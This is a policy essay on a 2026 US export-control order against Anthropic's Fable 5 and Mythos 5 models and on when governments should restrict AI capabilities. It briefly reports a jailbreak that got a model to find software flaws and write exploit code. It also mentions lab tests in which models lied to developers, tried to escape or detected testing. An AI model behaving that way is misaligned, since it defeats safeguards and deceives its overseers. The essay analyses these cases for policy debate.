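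At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From that moment it needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

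Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

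The law firm considered both grounds strained. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also advised that using software over the internet does not count as exporting it, and Congress was considering a bill to change that. A rule about particular countries had also never been the basis for a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world.

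The reasons for the order came out gradually and did not entirely agree:

- **The administration.** On 14 June Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported a senior official's view that the company's reaction to the warnings had led to the order.
- **Anthropic.** The company understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and the jailbreak narrow.
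- **The Commerce Department.** In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the model's risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the order and said that none needed to.

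Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, also found them, and every model tested could write the demonstration code. If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Officials could still have worried that a small gap in the safeguards meant a larger one elsewhere, because Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. The government has not published evidence that would resolve the question.

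On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of more than 100 American companies and government agencies. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported the number. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed unavailable, which makes sense if the government cared most about who had access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

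Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the original and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. That account is hard to reconcile with Kessler's explanation.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access to Fable the next day. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

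### A voluntary system with penalties

OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a wider release on 8 July. In early August, officials finished the voluntary framework that Trump's order required, but they did not publish it.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system without a law behind it. Companies know what happened to Anthropic, so they can hardly treat a request as optional. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

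The administration can reply that the order disclaims licensing and that no company has to take part. Kessler weakened this defence in July. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. This puts pressure on developers much as a licensing law would, but without telling them what standard they must meet or letting them appeal, as such a law normally does.

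Conner also warns that a president could use this power to punish opponents, and notes that the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the company's work for the Defense Department. But he accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic similarly supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

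An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers. Because Lutnick has withdrawn the order, the courts may never decide whether he could issue another.

### Early for biology, late for hacking

| Control | Date | What prompted it | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stronger safeguards | May 2025 | Tests that could not rule out dangerous uplift | Company policy, which Anthropic can revise |
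| EU code of practice | July 2025 | The spread of general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but explains duties in a binding law |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Experts' advice after an earlier veto | Binding duties to plan and report; no power to stop a release |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Predictions of severe harm | Similar to California's, from January 2027 |
| US executive order | June 2026 | The hacking ability of Mythos | Voluntary on paper |
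| Commerce Department letter | 12 June 2026 | A reported way around Fable's safeguards | Fully binding on one company, for 18 days |

The rules on biological weapons appear to be early, if Panjabi was right in October 2026 that AI had not yet removed the practical barriers to making one. For computer attacks, every control in the table is late under the any-use rule, because hackers were using language models by February 2024. The June measures could count as early if the danger is dated from the abilities of Mythos rather than from AI-assisted hacking in general.

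The Commerce Department's letter came exceptionally fast, one day after Jassy's warning. By comparison, American officials took more than four years to issue voluntary guidance after a journalist bought a smallpox fragment by mail. Lutnick could act quickly because he needed no new law and had to deal with only one company. That company ran the models on computers it controlled or could cut off, so it could withdraw the models worldwide in an evening.

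No government can recall a model whose weights anyone can download. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Users can then run their own copies and remove the safeguards. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, has published the weights of several of its models, which the US government therefore cannot recall.

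## The argument for restricting AI before a disaster

Because nobody can recall a published model, some people want governments to restrict dangerous AI capabilities before a disaster instead of after one. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some AI capabilities materially raise the chance of a mass-casualty event.
2. Once those capabilities are widely available, nobody can take them back.
3. A disaster would not reliably lead to sound controls in time.
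4. Governments can specify the controls well enough in advance.
5. The controls cost less than the harm they avert.

The first three premises imply that waiting is dangerous, and the last two imply that acting early would help. Some critics accept most of the case against waiting but doubt that restricting AI models is the right response.

### How much danger AI adds

The relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert advice Governor Newsom requested after his 2024 veto, recommends using it. By this standard, the evidence on biology is mixed, since the largest laboratory trial found that the models of 2025 gave novices no clear benefit.

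AI can also help defenders, as the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and AI could now put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

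Supporters of restrictions can reply that a modest increase in a small probability matters if the harm is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. That is an expected 1,000 deaths a year, and raising the chance by half through AI would add 500. A trial with 153 novices could not rule out an effect of that size. Defence is also harder in biology than in computing. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine takes months at best.

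Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence need not mean observed harm, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. Harm from AI is harder to predict. Physicists could calculate roughly how much energy a bomb would release, but no theory predicts how much advice a novice would need to become a capable attacker. The first premise is plausible for biology, but nobody has demonstrated it.

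### Capabilities that nobody can take back

The second premise is true only of models that people can download, called open-weight models. A company can switch off models that it runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. How soon a dangerous ability becomes permanent therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the most capable models.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models range from about three to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match the leaders' earlier scores. It puts the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. For hacking, Barry's analysis for the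 research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at six to seven months.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree that capabilities spread, but they see this as a reason not to restrict AI. If everyone will have a capability within months, restricting the leading models delays it only by those months. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck for AI. A single discovery that made models cheaper to train could defeat the policy. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limits on development become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they obstruct good uses as well as bad ones.

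Some researchers see a physical bottleneck for AI in the advanced chips that developers need in large numbers to train the most capable models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes controlling these chips, but concedes that better algorithms keep reducing the amount of computing a given ability requires, so the controls would delay the spread of a capability without stopping it.

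A few months' delay can still be useful because it gives society time to prepare. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Helen Toner*. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she presents using this time to prepare as a more realistic and less authoritarian strategy than trying to keep capabilities from spreading at all. Her strategy depends on the buffer, which would not exist if a leading developer published its model's weights on the first day.

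### The dispute over warning shots

Many people who want stricter rules for AI expect governments to do little until a smaller disaster makes the larger danger credible, and a few hope for such a disaster. Disasters attract attention, but as earlier cases showed, they lead to good rules mainly when the cause is clear and someone already has a workable proposal.

Other people doubt that any warning shot would be enough. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) focus mainly on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which they believe would kill everyone. They point out that AI models have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that the public barely reacted. They argue that each case was contrived or rare enough to dismiss, and that when a later model tries a little harder, the behavior will no longer seem new.

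They also expect people to learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with AI, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Developers might also be unable to explain an accident. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft in 1967, NASA's engineers identified the probable causes, including damaged wiring and a cabin full of pure oxygen, and redesigned the craft. AI developers usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

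Yudkowsky and Soares use Covid-19 as their main precedent. They argue that even the possibility of a laboratory leak should have been enough to end the riskiest virus research, but such research was continuing largely unhindered in August 2025. The United States has since ended federal funding for it. That weakens their example a little, although the decision took more than six years and covers only one country's public funding.

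The cause of an AI disaster could be just as hard to establish. A virus designed with an AI model's help might look no different from one designed without it. The best evidence would be the attacker's conversations with the model, but the developer might have deleted them, and would never have had them if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and weeks later it was still unclear whether the attackers had used AI. People can also get used to attacks that worsen gradually.

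This pessimism is more convincing for superintelligence than for weapons. People might learn little about a much stronger AI model from a disaster caused by a weak one. But if investigators traced a pandemic to a terrorist's use of AI, better safeguards on models and checks on DNA orders would address the danger that had just killed people.

A third group expects concern to grow without a disaster. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Days later Dario Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the most advanced AI. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts these events,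 none of which was prompted by a catastrophe.

Some people in this group add that most past disasters, such as oil spills, posed less personal danger to politicians than an AI catastrophe, which might kill them too. That danger gives politicians a reason to act only if they believe the warning. Franzen followed the same events and remained more worried about people who use AI to oppress and kill others. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that Amodei and other industry leaders have selfish reasons for wanting to slow AI, but also think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

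California, New York and the European Union have all adopted binding rules without an AI disaster, so governments do not need one to begin. Most of those rules stop short of firm limits on the models, and it is unclear whether governments would adopt such limits without a disaster. But someone who thinks a disaster is necessary can still accept the third premise, which is only that a disaster would not *reliably* lead to good controls. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think a minor catastrophe could lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials had already prepared the ban. They compare this to the United States invading Iraq after the attacks of September 2001, as some officials had already wanted to do.

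### The dispute over evidence

When Newsom vetoed California's first AI safety bill in 2024, he said regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued the same year that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies.

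Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to study in a laboratory, and an unprecedented harm leaves no data until it happens. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used calls for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues criticise the 17 researchers because five of them had industry ties that their article did not list, which is a reason to check the article's argument carefully but does not refute it.

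The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for instance by forbidding them to release a model. Process rules govern how they do it, for instance by requiring them to test the model and report the results. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing evidence.

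Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one, a government institute that studies AI risks. Opponents object that these measures would burden developers, but Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies had already promised to take the most demanding ones. Opponents also fear that process rules will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues respond that this would happen only if the information gathered under the rules persuaded legislators, and that evidence-based policy should work this way.

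Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which appeared four months later and recommended many of the same measures. The report counts simulations, tests and historical comparisons as evidence, and it urges governments to act while a policy window is open because early choices about a technology can be hard to reverse. The two sides therefore agree more than their papers' titles suggest.

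Neither paper defends a detailed ban written years ahead. Casper and colleagues allow that ignorance may justify postponing one, and the California report takes no position on particular bills. Governments can require testing and reporting without knowing which danger will turn out to be real. But to limit a model's release, they have to define the dangerous ability before anyone has seen it, so the fourth premise is much less secure for such limits.

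### Costs and the case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan think the downsides of restricting AI are easy to underestimate. They consider a government intervention "extraordinary" if it responds to predicted harm, restricts people who are not responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026, sent after they wrote this, had all three. Officials acted on a reported weakness rather than an attack, cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and used executive power without a new law.

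Such restrictions may also escalate. If a limit on the leading models gains only a few months, a government that wants longer protection will have to restrict downloadable models, and later ordinary online access to capable ones. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. The episode supports their warning about overreach, but it also suggests that normal lawmaking can correct it.

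One alternative to restricting AI is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Against computer attacks, this means paying people who report software flaws and using AI to test the defences of hospitals and power grids. In biology, it includes screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they criticise people who treat slowing AI progress as the main way to keep society safe, though they accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) warns that drastic interventions could make matters worse.

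Resilience also takes time. Protecting every hospital's computers could take years, while a company can withdraw a model in an evening. Resilience requires many agencies, legislatures and companies to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this. DNA screening, for example, has progressed slowly.

The case for resilience does not support waiting for a disaster. A legal duty to screen DNA orders is itself an access control, and it would be an early one if it came before the first AI-assisted biological attack. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with supporters of AI restrictions mainly about what to control early. They prefer measures aimed at suppliers, materials and vulnerable systems over those aimed at models. A government could do both, and Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on AI itself.

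Competition can increase the disadvantages of restricting models. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes AI development as a situation in which each developer does better by pressing ahead, whatever its rivals do, though all would be better off if everyone held back. It rates AI as less favourable to cooperation than successful cases of arms control on most of eight dimensions. These ratings are one author's judgements, and the same paper shows that restraint can last under certain conditions when rivals deal with each other repeatedly. A country that requires safety tests loses little if others do not follow, but one that stops training advanced models alone could lose its lead and still face the same danger from abroad. The fifth premise is therefore much easier to defend for tests and DNA screening than for a halt in one country.

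### Three rules for when to restrict

The premises do not determine when a restriction should begin. Governments could restrict AI models now, wait until a model has caused harm, or act when tests show that a model has a specified ability.

| Rule | What sets it off | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | Nothing further | The harm could be irreversible and come without warning | It also stops harmless models |
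| Wait for demonstrated harm | An attack or accident | The harm is limited and a late control still works | Nobody can recall downloadable models |
| Restrict at a capability threshold | A test result | Tests can detect the danger before release | Tests can miss the danger or come too late |

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a version of the first rule, a worldwide ceiling on the computing used to train a model. Licences, chip tracking and limits built into the chips would enforce it, though some of this hardware is not ready for use. They prefer a ceiling to tests of dangerous abilities because tests cannot find a danger nobody has thought to look for. Computing is also easier to measure, and officials can check it before a model exists.

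Supporters of early restrictions cite proposals for a ceiling of 10²⁵ calculations for training any one model and for closer scrutiny of computing clusters that can perform 10²⁰ calculations a second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours, so inspectors would need to know about the cluster before training began.

Any fixed ceiling also weakens with time. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a ceiling of 10²⁵ would, after three years, allow a model as capable as one that originally needed eight times as much. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the ceiling, lowering it when a model achieves the same results with less computing, and keep a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

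Casper and colleagues also defend thresholds based on computing or cost, at least until governments can assess models well themselves. Their defence works best for process rules, where a badly chosen threshold only causes some companies to do unnecessary paperwork. A mistake is far more serious if crossing the threshold bars a company from training its model at all.

A government that waits for demonstrated harm avoids needless restrictions, but it has to decide how much harm is enough to act. If theft counts, limits on AI's hacking abilities are justified today, because criminals have already used AI to steal data. A government that counts only mass casualties has to accept the first disaster. As the earlier decision example showed, waiting makes sense when a late control works about as well as an early one, but a late control is unlikely to work that well once people can download a dangerous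 model.

### Designing a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a compromise that lets a government decide on a restriction now but impose it only if a model proves able to do something dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want officials to be able to change both the metrics and the cutoffs.

Developers know their models best, but they lose money if a model fails the tests. Government agencies can use classified knowledge about weapons, but they may lack staff or come under political pressure. Independent testers have less at stake, but they often depend on the developer for access. One way to combine these strengths is for the developer to test every model, an outside group to repeat the most important tests, and a public official to use published rules to decide whether to restrict the model.

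The threshold also needs a margin below the dangerous level. Users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release, and the California report notes that models can often detect testing, so tests might underestimate the harm a model could do in real use. Anthropic applied a margin in May 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. A wider margin catches more of the dangerous models but restricts more of the harmless ones.

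Even a good test will sometimes miss a dangerous model, and one miss may be enough for a disaster if the developer publishes the weights. Suppose a test detects 90 percent of dangerous models and its errors are independent. If developers submit five dangerous models, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

The rule should also state how a restriction ends. Officials could lift it when the developer shows that its safeguards work, or when defenders have fixed the flaws the model can exploit. They could also set an expiry date, so that the restriction lapses unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. A restriction on one company's model has little value once people can download an equally capable one. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, so the company could not know what would end them.

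A threshold can fail even if the test is accurate. Officials may hesitate to enforce it once a popular product crosses it, or a company may redefine it under commercial pressure. The test may also measure the wrong ability. The American order of June 2026 relies on tests of hacking, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not trigger a review.

### Timing the trigger

A threshold has to leave enough time for the rule to take effect. Suppose enacting a rule takes *L* months and downloadable models trail the leading ones by *G* months. If the leading models reach a dangerous ability in month *T*, downloadable models will reach it in month *T* + *G*, and the rule must be in force by then. The latest month in which the trigger can fire is

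*T* + *G* − *L*

For example, suppose a rule takes 12 months and downloadable models trail the leading ones by 6 months. If the leading models reach the ability in January 2028, downloadable ones will follow in July 2028. To have the rule ready by then, legislators must start by July 2027, so the trigger has to come six months before any model has the ability. The table gives the latest safe time for the trigger for other combinations.

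| Time to enact the rule | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months after | 5 months after | 11 months after |
| 6 months | 3 months before | At the same time | 6 months after |
| 12 months | 9 months before | 6 months before | At the same time |
| 24 months | 21 months before | 18 months before | 12 months before |

Controls can take twelve months or much longer to put in place. California enacted a new law a year after Newsom's veto, and the EU took about five years to go from first proposing the AI Act to having the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. At the EU's pace and with a six-month lag, the trigger would have to fire about four and a half years early.

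No test can detect an ability that does not exist yet, so controls meant to take effect before a model becomes dangerous must be triggered by a weaker ability. METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. Mozilla's analysis of METR's data found that this length has doubled about every 5.5 months for the leading closed models. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous when it can handle 40-hour tasks. If the same pace continued, the leading models would have handled tasks of about 19 hours six months earlier, 13 hours nine months earlier and 4 hours eighteen months earlier. A legislature that takes a long time to act would therefore have to set the threshold so low that many harmless models would cross it.

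Governments can reduce this problem by passing the law in advance and activating it later. If activation takes one month and downloadable copies appear six months after the leading models reach the ability, officials have up to five months to confirm the danger before they must act. But this approach protects only against downloadable copies, so developers that sell access to the leading models need safeguards that work from the first day.

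The calculation also depends on the rule binding whoever publishes the weights. According to Mozilla, Washington considered and rejected a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026. A ban that covered only American developers would have gained little time. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leaders in December, while the Chinese model Kimi was 93 days behind.
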